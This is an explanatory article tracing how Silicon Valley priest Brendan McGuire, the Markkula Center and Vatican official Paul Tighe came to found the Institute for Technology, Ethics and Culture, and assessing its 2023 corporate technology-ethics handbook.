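# Father Brendan McGuire and the Founding of the Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture

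## How a Silicon Valley priest came to ask the Vatican for help

The Institute for Technology, Ethics and Culture (ITEC) is a joint initiative of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, at Santa Clara University in California, and the Vatican's culture department. The center's web page for the initiative, *Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture (ITEC)*, describes its purpose as bringing together leaders from business, government, universities, civil society and every faith to think harder about what technology does to people. The partners agreed to create it in 2019 and launched it publicly in 2023. Father Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley executive who became a parish priest, helped bring them together. By his account, the idea came from worried friends in the technology industry rather than from either institution.

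McGuire is Irish and earned degrees in engineering and computer science at Trinity College Dublin, where he studied cryptosystems in the 1980s, as Observer reported in *The Priest Inside Anthropic's A.I* (2026). He moved to the United States, where in the early 1990s he was executive director of the Personal Computer Memory Card International Association, the trade body behind the standard for the slot-in cards that gave early laptops more memory or a modem. Such bodies exist to get rival manufacturers to agree on things none of them can settle alone, and McGuire would later want the Vatican to do something similar.

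In 2000 he became a priest of the Diocese of San José, and he is now pastor of St. Simon, a parish in Los Altos with AI researchers among its members. He also spent more than twelve years as vicar general (a bishop's deputy in running a diocese) and as special adviser to two bishops, according to the biography in AI and Faith's *Fr. Brendan McGuire*. That experience probably matters here because most parish priests would have to work to get a bishop's attention for a question about computing, and McGuire may well have had it already.

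He also kept his old friends. "I left the tech industry, but it never really left me," he told Observer. In May 2026, he told journalists at the Vatican that some of those friends had become chief executives and finance chiefs. Vatican News published the interview, and Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Silicon Valley priest* (2026) reprinted it.

### The approach to the Vatican

McGuire gave the fullest version of the story in July 2023, just after ITEC's launch, in Voice of America's *New Handbook Highlights Ways to Develop Tech Ethically*. He said he had kept meeting his friends over the years, and that around 2013 their conversations became more serious. The friends told him that what was coming in AI was amazing, but also "frightening if we go down the wrong valley". They complained that "there's no mechanism to make decisions." They seem to have wanted somewhere to take their questions more than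 moral rulings on particular products. In the 2026 interview, McGuire added that some of them wanted to step back from the work because it had become too much for them, while others asked him what they could do.

He contacted Kirk Hanson, who then headed the Markkula Center at Santa Clara University. The center was a natural first call because Santa Clara is a Jesuit university, in the tradition of a Catholic religious order that runs colleges around the world, and is in the middle of the industry his friends worked in. Linda Markkula and her husband Mike, an early investor in Apple, provided the center's seed grant and first endowment in 1986. When it launched ITEC, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics (2023) said that it advises people in health care, government and business, and that it has worked with Salesforce, IBM and Microsoft on ethical standards for designing and deploying technology.

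McGuire also contacted a local bishop, whom he did not name. The three of them met and "brainstormed". They reasoned that the companies building the technology were global and would not take much notice of a pastor, or of a bishop whose authority stops at the edge of his diocese. But McGuire recalled saying that they could make some progress "if we could get somebody from the Vatican to pay attention".

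Someone then put him in touch with Bishop Paul Tighe, though McGuire did not tell Voice of America who. Tighe, also an Irishman, had trained as a lawyer and then as a moral theologian. He went to Rome in 2007 to work on Vatican communications and helped set up the pope's Twitter account. In 2015 Pope Francis appointed him to a post at the Pontifical Council for Culture, where he followed digital culture, ethics and contemporary literature.

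In 2022 Francis merged the council into a new Dicastery for Culture and Education, a dicastery being roughly the Vatican's equivalent of a ministry. One section promotes culture and looks after cultural heritage, and the other deals with Catholic schools and universities. Tighe became the dicastery's secretary, which makes him second in command. Reports written since then, including Voice of America's, tend to use the new name even for earlier events, but McGuire first dealt with the old council.

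### How far the story can be checked

Most of this comes from what McGuire recalled to reporters about a decade after the first conversations. Hanson does not seem to have published his own account. No published account appears to name the bishop. He could have been one of the two McGuire advised, but nobody has said so.

The dates are also imprecise. McGuire told journalists in May 2026 that he and Tighe had begun organizing "listening sessions" with people from the industry eight or nine years earlier, in 2017 or 2018. He also said he had held "small, one-on-one talks" with several companies over the past seven to nine years, according to Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026). Both figures are consistent with 2013 if his friends started to worry that year and organizing began only in 2017. That leaves a gap of about four years, and McGuire has not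 said when in that period the meeting with Hanson and the bishop took place. Tighe joined the culture department only in 2015, so any introduction to him in that job must date from then or later. McGuire's 2026 account also omits Hanson and the bishop, going straight from his friends' worries to the sessions with Tighe, though he was talking to reporters on the sidelines of a papal event and may just have been brief.

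Tighe remembers meeting McGuire, though not the chain of events that led to it. At the end of May 2026, in The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, he said his work had been taking him back and forth between Rome and Silicon Valley, where the Markkula Center was running its own discussions. There he met McGuire, "an Irish priest who had worked in technology". He said McGuire had many parishioners in the technology companies who were "anxious to harmonise their work and their faith".

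Tighe's recollection fits McGuire's account only in part. McGuire describes seeking out the Vatican and talks about former colleagues, executives who were alarmed by where AI was heading. Tighe describes coming across a priest during his travels and talks about churchgoers with a question of conscience. His recollection, as the newspaper reports it, includes no date and no appeal for help. Both accounts could be accurate, since a parish in Los Altos would have plenty of churchgoers who were also executives, and each man would naturally remember the part he was present for. But Tighe's words do not confirm that McGuire's request set anything in motion.

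There is also some evidence that the Vatican was already interested in technology ethics. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center, said in Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) that Francis told Tighe to go to the United States and, at some point, reportedly added, "Get the American Jesuit universities doing something about this." Green was repeating what he had heard, so the quotation deserves some caution. Voice of America also quotes McGuire as saying that Francis had asked Tighe to look into the ethics of digital technology. If both reports are right, the Vatican already wanted a partner like Santa Clara around the time McGuire was looking for a contact like Tighe, and the introduction would have taken much less persuasion than the story of a lone pastor suggests.

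Someone other than McGuire could also have made the connection. Green recalls first talking to Father Éric Salobir around 2014. Salobir, a French priest, helped start the Minerva Dialogues, closed-door meetings in Rome between technology leaders and Church officials.

### Why the Vatican, and not just a university

In a 2023 interview for Gizmodo's *The Vatican Releases Its Own AI Ethics Handbook*, McGuire said that technology executives from all over Silicon Valley had been coming to him for years to ask for help. He said the plan was to use the Vatican's "convening power" to gather executives from around the world.

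Those two statements are slightly at odds, since it seems odd that companies would ignore a parish priest their own executives were already coming to. The executives probably came as friends, or as people with something on their conscience, and a private conversation doesn't commit an employer to anything. When several companies are asked to send senior people to the same meeting, it matters who invites them.

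But a university has a reputation too, and the Markkula Center had access to technology companies. McGuire's list of people whom global companies would not respect included the pastor and the local bishop but not the center. Green told Religion News Service that in 2018, when scandals at Facebook had the whole valley talking about ethics, he and his colleagues were working with Google and other companies on ethics materials. He said that this did not always seem to make a difference, and that some of the companies involved "have had trouble with ethics". Universities can also convene meetings. Georgetown University organized one on AI for Chinese and Western scholars at Santa Clara in April 2019, and Tighe attended as a guest. So it would be too strong to claim that only the Vatican could have brought people together.

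Tighe made a narrower and better case in an interview that Green recorded in December 2021 and published in Green's *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He too used the phrase "convening power", which he explained by saying that the Vatican is not trying to be a world power in AI and has no commercial interest in how the technology turns out. "We do not have a horse in the race," he said. The Markkula Center, by contrast, works with technology companies and began with a gift from a technology investor. Executives from competing companies might reasonably expect a meeting in Rome to be less commercial.

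Tighe's other reason was the mix of people. He described a one-day seminar on AI that the Vatican had recently held with the German embassy to the Holy See. The speakers included a neuroscientist from Seattle, a moral theologian, a philosopher from Germany, the head of the European Union's human rights agency and a senior European representative of the engineers' association IEEE. They told him that they met people like themselves at most seminars, but not at this one. A good university could probably have put together the same panel, though it is harder to know whether all of them would have accepted. Tighe also admitted that part of the attraction has nothing to do with ethics, and that some visitors from Silicon Valley want to see the Vatican "because they are fascinated by its strangeness".

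The Church's structure also helped. The executives who first approached it were interested in religious traditions generally, The Irish Times reported, but Catholicism had a "corporate headquarters" they could go to. McGuire's reasoning about pastors and bishops applied from the companies' side too, since a multinational understands a head office. Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, made a similar point to Religion News Service in 2026. He said that a company that cares about ethics will look for forces able to bring "ethical heft to bear globally", and that the global Church has no real equal in this. Camosy is hardly neutral about his own Church, but his point about its reach is hard to dispute.

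Other facts weaken the convening argument. Tighe told Green that in the talks between the Vatican and Silicon Valley's secular leaders, the technology people "were the ones who did the inviting initially". This suggests that the Vatican's prestige mattered more for keeping the conversation going than for starting it. The Catholic name can also put people off. The Minerva Dialogues keep participants anonymous to protect those who do not want to link their companies to the Church, according to Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say* (2024). An invitation that some guests will accept only in private is less useful than McGuire's phrase implies, at least for anyone hoping to change what a company does in public.

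Attendance is also a poor measure of effect. When Green asked whether the conversations had led to action, Tighe said he was "not sure anything has turned into direct actions", because he doubted that the Church was yet an actor in the field. He also said that the Vatican attracts far more attention than many of its projects deserve, and that the projects themselves may be quite small.

Rome could add neutrality, curiosity value and a reach beyond California. The people in Santa Clara had staff who worked with engineers every week and a priest whose friends ran companies, which Rome largely lacked. Father Philip Larrey, who teaches a course on technology and AI at Boston College, told Religion News Service in 2024 that Catholic influence on AI was "not a unified or organized effort" and came from individuals using "their networks, friendships and relationships". By that account, McGuire's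 contacts were about as valuable as the Vatican's name, and the plan he worked out with Hanson and the bishop needed both.

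## The Vatican's technology meetings and the agreement of 2019

The Vatican also had its own contacts with Silicon Valley from at least 2016, which seem to have begun without McGuire. They ran through Éric Salobir, the French Dominican priest and former banker whom Green had known since about 2014. Heilweil (2019) reported in *Deliver Us From A.I.?* that Salobir heads Optic, a network the Dominican order created in 2012 to promote respect for human dignity in new technology.

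### The Minerva Dialogues

The Irish Times traces the Vatican's meetings with technologists to a 2016 conference in the Bay Area. A group of executives there, including Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, asked Salobir how they could contact the Vatican. "They wanted to alert us to something that ..." Tighe recalled. Executives and senior Church officials then met in the Dominicans' private library in central Rome, beside the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. The annual meetings that followed became known as the Minerva Dialogues. In 1633 the Inquisition forced Galileo to renounce his astronomy somewhere in the same complex. Hoffman told The Atlantic that he noticed portraits of inquisitors on the walls and found it "a little bit weird to be walking in voluntarily past these".

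The Atlantic instead reported that Salobir came to Hoffman's doorstep in California and that the Vatican invited the technologists. Tighe has said more than once that the industry made the first move, but he was in Rome, at the receiving end. Both versions may be partly right. Optic existed to court people like Hoffman, so Salobir could easily have been looking for executives when they came looking for the Vatican. The disagreement has some bearing on McGuire, whose story also starts with worried technologists turning to the Church. Churchmen have an obvious reason to prefer that version, since it is more flattering to be asked for help than to offer it.

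The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who was there or who said it. Salobir told Heilweil that executives who face ethical problems "can easily be blamed if something turns bad", and that it helps them to talk completely off the record. Tighe told Green that the early sessions centered on articles the Silicon Valley side had picked because readers with no technical background could follow them. The Vatican's academics brought ideas from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, which some of them had to translate into terms the technologists would understand. Tighe thought many of the best conversations happened outside the formal sessions, where people would try out ideas they might not put to the whole group.

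Some of the participants' names became public anyway. Religion News Service listed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, James Manyika, formerly of the McKinsey Global Institute, and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. The Irish Times added Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. On the Church's side, Tighe remembered people from the Vatican's justice and communications offices and from the pontifical universities in Rome. Catholic News Agency's *Minerva Dialogues* also mentions lawyers, philosophers and ethicists. McGuire's name appears on none of these lists, but given the rule, that is weak evidence that he was absent. McGuire told Crux that Tighe had attended "Minerva talks" in California for several years, while the other accounts place the dialogues in Rome. He may have been using the name loosely for a related set of visits.

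Tighe told The Irish Times that the speed of AI development struck him first, and then the number of fields it would affect. At one session, speakers showed how AI could improve diagnosis and tailor treatment to the patient. He remembers thinking that if nobody fixed unequal access to health care, this would be "great for some" and would widen the gap for everyone else. Hoffman recalls that when he suggested AI might make a better criminal judge than a human once engineers had fixed its faults, a Catholic participant asked whether people have a right to be judged by people. The most concrete result Tighe claimed for such exchanges, when he spoke to Green in 2021, was that people like Hoffman would now come to Rome and take part in public.

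### What Francis asked for

Tighe recalls that Pope Francis called him in "about 2018", after some business people had visited the pope and told him that the Church needed to think more deliberately about AI. Francis told Tighe to "try and develop these contacts and keep in touch". In his interview with Green, Tighe said the visitors were ethically minded business leaders from Europe, and that Francis turned to him because the pope knew the Pontifical Council for Culture was already interested.

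The council discussed AI at its plenary assembly in November 2017 and decided to work on the subject with another Vatican department, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. If Tighe has the year right, the pope was encouraging something that had already begun. As Tighe remembers it, the pope's request did not mention American Jesuit universities, which is the part Green had heard about secondhand. Francis may have said that on another occasion. In Tighe's account, though, Europeans prompted the pope's request, and neither McGuire nor Santa Clara was involved.

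Tighe said that following up the request led to the Centre for Digital Culture, which later became ITEC's partner. Elsewhere in the interview he gave a different reason for the centre. As the talks with Silicon Valley went on, he realized he needed expertise from well beyond the Vatican, and he looked for it in the worldwide network of Catholic universities. The two reasons are compatible, and the second helps explain what he would want from a place like the Markkula Center.

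### The conference of September 2019

The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, led by Cardinal Peter Turkson, and the Council for Culture, led by Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, jointly organized "The Common Good in the Digital Age", a conference in Rome from September 26 to 28, 2019. In Catholic social thought, the common good means the shared conditions that let all people and communities flourish. The Dicastery's *The Common Good in the Digital Age* (2019) announced "a seminar of experts" two days before the conference opened.

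The participants met at the Jesuits' headquarters. The organizers counted about 100 of them, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Common Good in the Digital Age (26-28 September 2019)* (2019). Four years later, McGuire told Voice of America that about 270 people had attended. The organizers' figure is probably more reliable because they published it on the last day of the conference, although more people could have joined for particular sessions.

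Forbes' *Vatican's Conference Confronts AI, Technology and Morality* (2019) reported that speakers included representatives of Mozilla, Western Digital, NATO and the Markkula Center. Nobel Peace Prize laureate Jody Williams also took part. Besides AI, the conference covered cybersecurity, drones, nuclear weapons and the effect of automation on jobs. According to Lyman (2019), in *Here's What Happened When Reid Hoffman and Other Tech Bigwigs Went to...*, executives from Facebook and Accenture also attended. But Gavin Corn, Facebook's director of cybersecurity, said he came in a personal capacity.

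Tighe told the opening session that ideas of what is moral date from a time when people lived among neighbors who shared their values, and that the task now was to find shared values in "the largest and most diverse community possible". Duncan (2019) reported in *Vatican summit highlights dangers in tech revolution* that Tighe suggested the Church could contribute its tradition of natural law, which holds that people can work out basic moral principles by reason. Tighe also said that the industry had made "a turn to ethics" after seeing bad actors misuse tools built with good intentions.

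The guests from industry were fairly blunt about why that might not be enough. Hoffman said he liked to invest in companies that appeal to one or more of the seven deadly sins, because that is how a product reaches billions of people. He said LinkedIn appealed to greed, though its real aim was to help people improve their working lives. He also said the first company to release a new product tends to win the market, which leaves little time to consider ethics. Mitchell Baker, who chaired Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said Silicon Valley companies had "assumed the product they built was the common good" and now realized that it was not. The International Association of Jesuit Universities (IAJU) published that remark. Baker thought people could still agree on something general, but would then have to build it into "some organization and structure that's actually effective".

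Corn's example was the attack earlier that year on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, that killed 51 people. The gunman streamed it live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Corn said the company removed the video ten minutes after the police raised the alarm, when it had fewer than 200 views. Users then made about 900 altered versions. Facebook blocked 1.5 million copies within a day, 1.2 million of them during upload, but the video still spread. It was an awkward case for a meeting about shared values because, as Corn said, everyone already agreed that nobody should show the video. Facebook had difficulty acting on that agreement fast enough.

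### Francis's address

Francis received the participants on September 27. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar*, Pope Francis (2019) began with a point from *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on the environment. He said that how much humanity gains from technology depends on how ethically people use it, so responsibility and values have to grow along with technical power. Without that growth, he said, a "technocratic paradigm", the promise of unlimited and uncontrolled progress, takes over and may crowd out every other kind of development.

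He then said the participants aimed to find criteria and "fundamental ethical parameters" for the problems that technology raises. He admitted that this was hard for specialists from all over the world, who would need principles in a language everyone could accept. He asked for "creative fidelity, not rigid imitation", because he didn't think that repeating old teaching would be enough.

Both of his examples included a possible benefit and a possible harm. Robots could spare people dangerous and repetitive work, or they could be used to raise profits, depriving thousands of workers of their jobs and dignity. AI could give more people access to reliable information, or it could spread false data, manipulate the opinions of millions and endanger the institutions that keep the peace.

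He then warned, in his best-known line, that if technological progress became an enemy of the common good, it would lead back to "a form of barbarism dictated by the law of the strongest". The warning directly follows a sentence about inequality, and the barbarism he had in mind was powerful people doing as they like to weak ones, though out of context the line can sound like a prediction about machines. He ended hopefully, saying that technology could make a better world possible if an ethic of freedom, responsibility and fraternity went with it. He did not propose a new institution or mention ITEC.

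### Who came from Santa Clara

In an account for the Markkula Center that October, Green reported that he was a keynote speaker at the conference and presented the center's framework for ethical decisions and its materials on ethics in technology practice. Don Heider, by then the center's executive director, also attended and met the pope. According to IAJU, participants spent most of the meeting discussing how to find common moral laws, and Green offered the framework as a starting point.

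By then the center had its own connections in Rome. Green had met Tighe that April at the Georgetown meeting in Santa Clara. Religion News Service dates Tighe's visit to later in the year, after the conference, but Green's date is probably right because he was there. Green also told Heilweil that he had joined one of Optic's private meetings in 2019, where participants discussed whether technology would centralize power or spread it.

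Green's account does not mention McGuire, and neither do the organizers or the reporters who covered the event. He described the attendance to Voice of America in a way that suggests he was in the room, but the types of guest in that article (chief executives, experts in robotics and cyberwarfare) are nearly the same as those in Duncan's 2019 report. He may have attended, and he may have helped to get people there, but nobody seems to have said so in print.

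### What "founded in 2019" means

The 2019 date rests mainly on one sentence in a July 2023 Voice of America article, which says that the Markkula Center and the Vatican "officially created" ITEC that year after a few years of informal collaboration. The reporter gave no month and cited no document. *Meet the Silicon Valley priest advising tech companies on artificial intelligence ethics* (Mares, 2026) says that McGuire co-founded ITEC in 2019 as "a formal partnership" between the center and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. That dicastery did not exist until 2022, so the description must be at least partly retrospective, and it may come from the same people who spoke to Voice of America.

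Records from 2019 to 2021 would be better evidence, but no announcement or dated ITEC page from those years has come to light, and neither partner appears to have published a signed agreement. Green did not mention a new institute with the Vatican in his October 2019 account of the conference for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, though it would have been a natural place to do so. ITEC is also not mentioned in his long interview with Tighe about the Vatican's work on AI in December 2021. The center has posted a description of ITEC as an interfaith and cross-cultural "collaborative and creative space", but the description is undated. When the center announced ITEC's "formation" in June 2023, it did not mention 2019 and described ITEC as its own initiative, developed with support from the Vatican, which is a looser arrangement than a formal partnership between equals.

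The sources do not show whether the agreement came before or after the conference. Voice of America mentions the agreement first, but its account may not be chronological.

Green has said that after April 2019 he and Tighe worked together on two projects. One gathered scholars from Catholic universities to discuss AI, and the other gathered Catholic leaders in the technology industry who wanted AI to be developed ethically. The second sounds like an early ITEC. Green, the center's director of technology ethics, had not met Tighe until that April, so the "few years" of informal collaboration before 2019 probably took place through McGuire's listening sessions, or perhaps through Hanson. Most likely, the two sides agreed in 2019 to turn these contacts into a shared project. It is unknown whether they signed anything or were already calling it ITEC.

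ITEC is also separate from the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement of principles that Microsoft and IBM signed. The Rome Call came out of a February 2020 conference held by a different Vatican body, the Pontifical Academy for Life. The work with Santa Clara had no comparable public event. The scholars met online because of the pandemic, and in December 2021 Tighe was still describing the other project simply as "a group of Catholic technology leaders in Silicon Valley".

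## The public launch and the handbook of 2023

The project became public on June 28, 2023, when the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics announced that it had formed ITEC and released the institute's first product, a handbook for companies. The center cited a study by the consulting firm Deloitte in which nearly 90% of the business leaders surveyed had no framework for putting ethical principles into practice. The center said ITEC would fill that gap, in addition to its broader mission of convening leaders.

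The center did not report how many people Deloitte asked or what counted as a framework, so the 90% is hard to interpret. Deloitte also sells advice on this kind of problem, and in 2020 it published a report on ethics in technology with the Markkula Center and the World Economic Forum. The general complaint is easier to believe. Ann Gregg Skeet, who directs leadership ethics at the center and co-wrote the handbook, told Gizmodo that companies increasingly agreed on principles such as accountability and transparency. She saw less agreement about "what to actually do".

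Voice of America reported that the authors had been working on the handbook for a few years and felt more urgency after ChatGPT was released.

### Who did what

*Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies* (Flahaux, Green and Skeet, 2023) is mainly for executives and managers. José Roger Flahaux is a retired executive who ran operations and supply chains at SanDisk and other hardware companies, and he teaches engineering management at San José State University. The book reflects his background, with a checklist for every stage, sample performance dashboards and a chart for deciding who is accountable for what. Brian Green and Skeet brought the center's experience of advising companies on ethics and corporate culture.

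Tighe and Heider each wrote a short introductory note. Steve Milligan, a former chief executive of the disk-drive maker Western Digital, wrote the foreword. In it he admits that he was skeptical at first, thinking that companies already did this and were doing fine.

McGuire is not one of the handbook's authors, and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics did not name him in its announcement. Sources describe his role differently. In *Meet the Silicon Valley Priest Helping Vatican Push for Ethical AI*, the center called him a member of ITEC's steering committee. Gizmodo called him an adviser, as did the center when it posted an extract from the Gizmodo article on its website. The profile by Mares (2026) calls him a co-founder, as does National Catholic Reporter's *Brendan McGuire*, an author biography of a kind writers often supply themselves. He could have held all three roles, but only "co-founder"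 means that he helped start ITEC.

The handbook's acknowledgements give that claim some support. Flahaux and colleagues write that in 2018 Tighe, Heider and McGuire "began discussing how to promote ethical thinking in technology", and that these conversations eventually led to ITEC and the handbook. They credit the vision of "these early leaders". The acknowledgements are better evidence than the later profiles because people inside the project wrote them in 2023.

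The account in the acknowledgements also differs from the one McGuire gave Voice of America a few weeks later. He named Kirk Hanson and a local bishop, while the acknowledgements name Heider, Hanson's successor. Both accounts can be true if McGuire first brainstormed with Hanson and the talks with Tighe became serious only after Heider arrived. The year 2018 also fits McGuire's dating of his listening sessions with Tighe. But Green did not meet Tighe until April 2019, so the authors may have heard the story from the three men themselves. They do not say when ITEC itself began, so the 2019 date is no more certain than before.

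The money came from private donors. Flahaux and colleagues thank the Lucas Brothers Foundation and Dan and Charmaine Warmenhoven, whom they describe as friends of the project from the beginning. "Without their support none of this could have happened," they write. The center also credits the Vatican with "support," but it has not said whether that included money.

### From a principle to a product

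McGuire told the San Francisco Examiner that the handbook was "a how-to, a checklist". It begins, though, with principles, which come in four layers. At the top is one "anchoring principle": "Our actions are for the Common Good of Humanity and the Environment." Below it are seven guiding principles, which ask a company to:

1. Respect people's dignity and their rights
2. Support human well-being
3. Invest in humanity, for example through sound institutions and long-term thinking
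4. Work for justice, including fair access and a diverse, inclusive workforce
5. Treat the Earth as belonging to every living thing
6. Hold people and organizations accountable for what they do
7. Make its decisions and systems open and explainable

These divide into 46 "specifying principles". The bottom layer consists of "action principles", which are supposed to be concrete enough for an employee to act on.

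Privacy shows how the layers work. The first guiding principle holds that all people deserve respect and equal treatment because they are human. One of its specifying principles is that technology should protect personal data and keep it confidential. In the matching action principle, the company promises to "not collect more data than necessary" and to store what it collects in the way that best protects privacy. Flahaux and colleagues then apply this to health and financial records. A company should follow the law on storing these records and avoid collecting extra data with them. It should also ask how well its own people would want their data protected, and consider adding protection beyond what the law requires.

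An engineer could apply that, but much depends on the word "necessary". A hospital's booking system needs fairly little information about a patient, while a company that earns its money from targeted advertising could argue that it needs almost everything. The handbook has no test for deciding what counts as necessary. Elsewhere it offers a template for an encryption rule, but the company has to fill in the strength of the encryption and the system for classifying data.

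Gizmodo described the 46 as "actionable steps", but Flahaux and colleagues work out only nine action principles, which cover eight of the 46. The rest are general commitments of a sentence or two, such as one that has a company supporting efforts to resolve conflicts "from the smallest to the largest scales". They defend this by arguing that a rule for every situation would make an endless list, and that the more rules a company has, the more often they conflict. They expect each company to write its own rules with the people who do the work.

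The five stages are a plan for getting such rules into a company's products:

| Stage | Who leads it | What would happen to the privacy rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leadership commitment | Chief executive | The board commits to the effort, adopts an anchoring principle and a public policy statement, and appoints a senior "technology ethics champion" |
| 2. Baseline assessment | Ethics champion | Surveys and interviews establish what the company does about privacy now, and whether employees know its principles |
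| 3. Governance framework | Ethics champion | The company writes its own rule on data, and the board approves the framework |
| 4a. Mindset and culture | Head of human resources | Staff get training, and managers add ethics to job descriptions and performance reviews |
| 4b. Products and services | Head of product development | Limits on data collection go into the product's written requirements, and reviewers check the design against them |
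| 5. Continuous improvement | Ethics champion | Managers track a few measures at regular meetings, and the board reviews the results every year |

The handbook's most useful idea is probably in stage 4b, which writes ethical requirements into the product specification. Engineers build to the specification, so if it limits data collection, the quality department can check that limit as it would check safety or battery life, without relying on anyone to remember the company's values. Flahaux and colleagues borrow part of this from a 2021 standard by the engineers' association IEEE, which describes how to find out what the people affected by a product care about and turn it into design requirements.

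The plan is less convincing about leadership. The handbook attributes the failure of ethics programs partly to leaders who make symbolic gestures and companies that slip back into old habits. It cites Boeing's 737 MAX airliner as a case in which a good ethical culture decayed after changes at the top, with fatal results. Its remedy is a comprehensive system that is hard to dismantle. But the first stage requires a board and chief executive who are already committed, so the companies that most need the system are the least likely to install it.

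### How Catholic the handbook is

Neither the Vatican nor Pope Francis wrote the handbook, though some press coverage suggested otherwise. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that the Vatican had released "its own" handbook, and its article described the ethics in it "as defined by the Pope". The technology site GadgetMatch ran a headline that the Markkula Center reposted as *The Vatican Wrote a Handbook on AI Ethics*. The three authors worked in California and share the copyright with the center. The center, ITEC and Santa Clara University published the handbook. The disclaimer at the front describes ITEC as a collaboration between the center and "interested people in business and technology", and does not mention the Vatican.

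The Vatican's visible contribution to the handbook is Tighe's note, in which he calls the book the result of a "somewhat unlikely cooperation" between the center, industry professionals and the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. In his statement for the June press release, he instead called it "a trusted collaboration".

Still, the ideas at the top of the list have a Catholic history. The Church's usual definition of the common good comes from the Second Vatican Council, a worldwide meeting of bishops in the 1960s, which also based its social teaching on the dignity of the person. Flahaux and colleagues define the common good similarly, as the "preconditions" for shared flourishing, such as education, health care, a clean environment and the rule of law. They also include subsidiarity, the idea that the people closest to a problem should decide it unless there is good reason to go higher.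 Pope Pius XI set out that principle in a 1931 encyclical. Subsidiarity is not on any of the lists of corporate principles that Flahaux and colleagues reprint from Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Google.

The handbook makes no religious argument. It bases human dignity only on people's "fundamental nature as human beings", whereas a Catholic theologian would normally say that people have dignity because God made them in his image. Its bibliography contains no papal document, and its sample policy statement for companies cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. McGuire spoke more freely in an interview with Voice of America. "We're co-creators with God when we make these technologies," he said, though he also said the guidelines weren't just for Catholics.

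Parts of the method would make some Catholic moralists uneasy. The authors recommend the center's standard procedure for ethical decisions, which looks at a problem through six "lenses", including the common good and utilitarianism. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences, and the Church rejects it as a complete account of right and wrong. The authors also write that none of their principles can be absolute, because principles such as privacy and safety may conflict and people have to use judgment. This is sensible advice about privacy, but the principles also include respect for human dignity, which Catholic teaching does not allow anyone to trade away.

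Tighe did not treat this as a compromise. He wrote that the handbook recognizes "the legitimate plurality of belief and value systems" among people in technology, and that it appeals to generally accepted human ideals. Catholic News Agency reported the remark without treating it as a problem. Tighe had made a similar point about natural law at the 2019 conference, and on that view a Catholic can leave God out of a management handbook without giving up much. The handbook's choice of principles is recognizably Catholic, but a reader who shares none of the Church's beliefs could accept nearly every principle.

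### Working inside companies before the law arrives

McGuire's case for the handbook was mostly about timing. He wanted to reach the people who design products and write the code, and "not wait for some regulator to say, 'You can't do that.'" Skeet said executives were stuck in "analysis paralysis" while they waited to see what the rules would be. Companies designing products that summer could not have known what the law would require, because the European Parliament had just passed its draft of the AI Act that June and the White House had published only policy ideas.

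Flahaux and colleagues add a more self-interested reason. They warn that industry leaders will be caught in a "quagmire" of inconsistent and even contradictory laws if they do not quickly adopt a credible framework of their own. This warning would probably work on a chief executive, but it also sounds like the argument industries usually make when they would prefer to regulate themselves.

The obvious objection to the handbook is that nobody can enforce a voluntary code. Bhalla et al. (2025), writing about ethical frameworks in general, observe that people tend to adopt them where there is little or no regulation, and that compliance usually depends on social pressure and rewards, less often on formal sanctions. The handbook fits that description. Its authors say they are not interested in "mandating adoption", and the company's own executives fill in the checklists. The authors expect outside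 bodies to certify products eventually, but they could not name one that would certify a company under their system.

They are stricter with customers. A company should monitor how people use its products in as close to real time as possible, notify users who break the rules, and require them to put things right. The company would have to reconcile this monitoring with the promise to collect no more data than necessary.

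Google is an awkward example for the handbook. The handbook reports that Google used the Markkula Center's earlier training materials to shape its thinking on AI ethics, and it reprints Google's AI principles, including a list of applications the company would not pursue. Yet in Santa Clara Magazine's *The Pope, AI, and Us*, Skeet cited Google as a company whose practice fell short of its principles. She said it had promised to be socially responsible and had then built an AI tool for producing news stories that could undermine both the accuracy of journalism and the business that pays for it. Skeet concluded that even well-staffed and well-meaning companies struggle to meet their own standards and therefore need more guidance. A skeptic could conclude instead that more guidance may not help, since Google already had principles, guidance and plenty of staff when it built the tool.

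The deeper difficulty is profit, because American corporate law, as Flahaux and colleagues acknowledge, still expects directors to put long-term shareholder value first. They argue that ethics creates trust and trust creates value, so ethical conduct eventually benefits shareholders too. They advise slowing down a product that would make money quickly but damage society, because the damage will eventually reach the company. That may well be true over twenty years, but an executive with a quarterly target and a competitor about to launch has much less reason to act on it, and nothing in the handbook requires them to.

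In the Gizmodo interview, McGuire said that "major guardrails are absolutely necessary" and that he expected governments to put them in place "in time". He thought the handbook could help companies meet the necessary standards well before then. The handbook is consistent with this view, since one of its 46 principles is that governments should promote accountability through regulations and laws. McGuire's reply addresses the suspicion that ITEC was trying to keep regulators away, but he concedes the point about enforcement, because a company can ignore the handbook without penalty until those laws arrive.

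### Whether anyone has used it

No company appears to have said publicly that it has adopted the handbook. As of October 2026, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics named no adopters and cited no independent evaluation on ITEC's web page, though it would have good reason to publicize a success. This is weak evidence, because much of the page still has its 2023 wording. A company could also have downloaded the free PDF and rewritten the parts it liked, as the authors encourage, without telling anyone.

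Two men who praised the book at its launch were not outside judges. The authors thank both for helping with the project. Milligan, who had already left Western Digital, wrote that he wished he had had the book when he ran the company. Larry Sonsini, a founding partner of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, called the book "thoughtful and pragmatic" in the center's announcement.

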